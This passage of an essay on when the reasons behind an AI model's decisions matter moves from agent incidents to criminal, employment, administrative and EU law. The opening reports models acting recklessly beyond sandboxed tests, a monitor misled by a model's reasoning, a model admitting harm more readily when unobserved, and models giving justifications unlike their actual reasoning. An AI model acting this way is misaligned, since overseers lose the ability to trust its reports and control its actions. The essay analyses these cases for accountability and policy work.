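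Anthropic found no attempt to conceal the actions. This matters because investigators can see what a reckless model did from its records, but could not rely on those records if the model concealed its actions. The evidence is not entirely reassuring, though, because Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. A model can also mislead a monitor without hiding anything. One of Anthropic's monitors, which read chains of thought, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

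An investigator only needs to understand the reason well enough to choose between remedies. Anthropic never found a single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it found that more alignment training reduced such reasoning on a new test. That result is enough to justify more of that training.

Some remedies also work whatever the cause. Both organisations improved the security of their test environments, and Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. The hotel could similarly remove its agent's permission to delete bookings without knowing why the agent deleted them. These measures should come first, since nobody has to explain the behaviour before taking them. But many customers pay for agents that can use the internet, so a developer can't protect everyone by disconnecting its agents. The more access an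 agent needs for its work, the more the developer needs to know what would make it misuse that access.

The hotel would struggle to run an investigation like these. AISI had full access to the models' chains of thought and could rerun the models from any point, but ordinary customers often see less. Henselmans and colleagues had to leave GPT-5.4 out of their analysis of reasoning because OpenAI encrypted the model's reasoning, and they received only summaries of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's. If the hotel's agent deleted the bookings, the engineer might have to ask the developer why, although the developer would have a stake in the answer.

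### Legal rules about reasons

In the tasks discussed so far, a model's reasons matter because they help people predict what it will do or choose a remedy. Some legal rules require a court to judge reasons too, even if nobody needs to predict anything.

Criminal law is the most familiar example. According to Just Security, liability generally requires a wrongful act and a culpable mental state. A driver who kills a pedestrian may be guilty of murder, a lesser crime or nothing, depending on whether the driver meant to do it, took a reckless risk or could not have stopped in time. Prosecutors can prove the mental state with circumstantial evidence, such as a threat the driver sent that morning.

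Intent is usually narrower than a motivating reason. Someone who steals bread for a hungry child and someone who steals it for fun both intend to steal, and both are guilty, though their reasons may affect the sentence. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) adds that intent in law is a practical tool, which courts often infer or assign without claiming to know a person's inner state. On that view, a court could apply the idea of intent to an AI agent without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

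An AI agent generally cannot commit a crime, since the law puts duties on persons. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares telling AI to follow the law with saying that "cows should follow the law". Ayres and Balkin warn in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that if liability depends on intention and AI has none, people might escape liability by having AI do what they could not lawfully do themselves. For example, a hotel manager who wanted to defraud guests could tell an agent to raise revenue and then not ask how it did so.

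Courts can deal with part of this problem by examining the manager's mental state instead. The agent's reasons would then be evidence of what the manager knew. If the manager had read a chain of thought in which the agent planned to charge guests twice, the manager could hardly claim ignorance of the plan.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey human laws. Developers would then need some standard for an agent's intent, because many laws refer to intent. Fraud, for instance, requires intent to deceive, so a test of whether an agent refuses to commit fraud has to distinguish a lie from an honest mistake.

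US employment law has one rule that depends on reasons and another that depends mainly on results. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a requirement that excludes one group more than another without being necessary for the job. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma or test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company had not shown that they related to the work. The employees did not have to prove that the company meant to discriminate.

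Suppose the hotel uses a program to choose applicants for interview, and it picks 30 of every 100 men and 18 of every 100 women. The women's rate is 60% of the men's. A common rule of thumb from 1978 US guidelines treats anything below 80% as a warning sign. The hotel can find this gap with an outcome check.

Those figures could come from a program that marks women down for being women, or from one that requires experience of night shifts, which fewer of the women have. The first program is unlawful, but the hotel may be able to defend the second if the job involves night work. The legal decisions can differ even though the checked results are the same, so the answer to the two-systems question is yes.

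A counterfactual test gives a court most of what it needs here. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described the usual test of causation as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. Changing only the applicant's stated sex would miss a program that inferred sex from other details, such as membership of a women's football team, so the hotel would have to vary those details too.

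In April 2025 the US president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which concern results. If governments enforce that rule less, the rule against disparate treatment, which concerns reasons, becomes more important. An applicant who has to prove disparate treatment will need evidence of what the program relied on, and the company that runs the program can collect that evidence much more easily.

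Administrative law offers an even clearer example of one result with two sets of reasons. Between 1937 and 1940, the managers of an American company bought its shares while it was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had to approve the reorganisation, refused to let them exchange those shares for shares in the new company. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court set aside the SEC's order because the legal principles the SEC had relied on did not support it. The SEC then reached the same result for different reasons, based on its own experience and the statute, and the Court upheld the new order in 1947.

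Under the Chenery rule, a court judges an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave when it acted, and the agency's lawyers can't defend it later with better ones. The court mainly checks whether the stated reasons are sound, and normally doesn't ask whether they actually motivated the officials.

An agency could meet this standard too easily with AI by letting one model decide an application and having another write a sound justification for the decision. Henselmans and colleagues were able to compare reasoning with later justifications for eight of their nine models. The reasoning and the justifications often differed in kind, yet the models could usually defend the justifications. A court that read only the justification might find nothing wrong.

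Courts sometimes check whether a stated reason is the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government said it wanted to ask about citizenship in the census to help enforce voting rights. The Supreme Court concluded from the record that this reason was contrived and sent the decision back. It could do so because officials had left emails and memos that didn't fit their explanation. If a model made the decision, its chain of thought might be the closest thing to that record, and it would be less useful as evidence if the model were less monitorable.

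Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations make using certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit. A person can ask the organisation to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision significantly affects them and they think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

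Under the Act, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of the rules for high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for the kinds of system that Article 86 covers. The proposal would not change Article 86's date, but it would delay the provisions that define a high-risk system. If those provisions apply later than Article 86, it is unclear how useful the right will be in the meantime.

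An explanation under Article 86 is useful only if it is true, because the applicant needs to know what to challenge. But it doesn't have to describe the whole network. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted a similar right in data protection law, in a case where an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment of her finances. The court held that giving her a complicated formula would not be an adequate explanation, but that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. A company could get that information from a counterfactual test.

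### Accountability without motives

*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not make AI more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. It begins with the incidents of 2026, and describes the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a "conspiracy". In criminal law that word implies an agreement and an intention to carry it out, so proving the charge against people would require evidence of their intentions. It is hard to say whether the word fits the agents if nobody can tell what they were trying to achieve.

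One reply is that people can hold a company to account without knowing its model's motives. Under strict liability, whoever is responsible for a risk pays for the harm it causes, even if they were not at fault. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online post, compares AI to farm animals. If a farmer's cows trample a neighbour's crops, the farmer commonly has to pay, and the court does not need to know why the cows did it. Under the post's proposal, whoever deploys a model would be liable in the same way, so a company could not avoid liability by using an open-weight model from someone else.

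Strict liability gives companies a reason to take precautions. If the hotel's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing €1 million of harm, the hotel should expect to pay €10,000 a year on average. A safeguard that halves the risk saves €5,000 a year, so the hotel should buy one that costs €3,000. Neither the court nor the guests need to know why the agent might fail.

The incentive weakens when the harm is larger than the company can pay. If a company worth €10 million has a 1% chance each year of causing €1 billion of harm, the average harm is €10 million a year, but the company can lose only about €100,000 a year on average. It would refuse to spend €200,000 a year on a safeguard that prevented all of the harm. Compulsory insurance could help, although insurers would want to know how likely the model was to fail in situations nobody had tested.

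Liability also moves some of the work of checking reasons to the company. The post predicts that liability will make AI companies invest more in safeguards and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. That is probably right, since a company that has to pay for every accident will want to know what causes them. Strict liability is a good way to decide who should pay, but somebody still has to find out how to prevent the next accident.

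Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* objects that damages only move money between two parties and do nothing to condemn wrongdoing. A conviction publicly condemns the conduct, and can lead a court to order a model withdrawn or put the company on probation. The article proposes an offence aimed at companies, so a court would examine whether the company could have prevented the harm, without having to find a guilty mind in its model.

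Limiting an agent's access also doesn't require knowing its motives, and unlike damages, it can prevent harm, for example by blocking the transfers an agent would need to steal money. The drawback is that the agent does less useful work, and it may still do harm within its limits. The hotel could keep its agent away from the payment code, which would lose it €10,000 a year if the agent is steady. That is sensible while the engineer can't tell which kind of agent it is. A developer that relies on its model for much of its safety research could lose far more by restricting the model, so it would gain more from a reliable way to check the model's reasons.

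The table gives the check that each task needs, starting with one that needs no reasons.

| Task | Check it needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Using a proof, or a calendar that someone has compared with a trusted one on every date | Outcome check | The check covers every case in which anyone will rely on the result. |
| Approving a system for untested conditions | Outcome checks, plus counterfactual tests of whatever will change; limits on damage can replace some of these | Good results may depend on something that the new setting lacks. |
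| Accepting research that nobody can judge soon | A full record of the experiments and an independent rerun, plus a reason check on choices that the record doesn't explain | One planned test and the best of 40 can look the same. |
| Investigating an incident | A reason check precise enough to choose between remedies | The same damage can have causes that need different repairs. |
| Deciding criminal guilt | A reason check on the people involved, usually from circumstantial evidence | The same act can be a serious crime, a lesser one or an accident. |
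| Finding disparate treatment | Counterfactual tests of the protected characteristic and of details that reveal it | The law forbids relying on the characteristic. |
| Finding disparate impact | An outcome check on each group's success rate, then a check on whether the job needs the requirement | An employer can be liable without intending to discriminate. |
| Reviewing a US agency's decision | A check that the reasons it gave at the time are sound, plus a reason check if they seem contrived | The agency cannot defend the decision with new reasons later. |
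| Explaining a decision under Article 86 | A faithful account of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected needs to know what to challenge. |
| Compensating a victim under strict liability | A check on what harm occurred and what caused it | The responsible party pays whatever the model's reasons were. |
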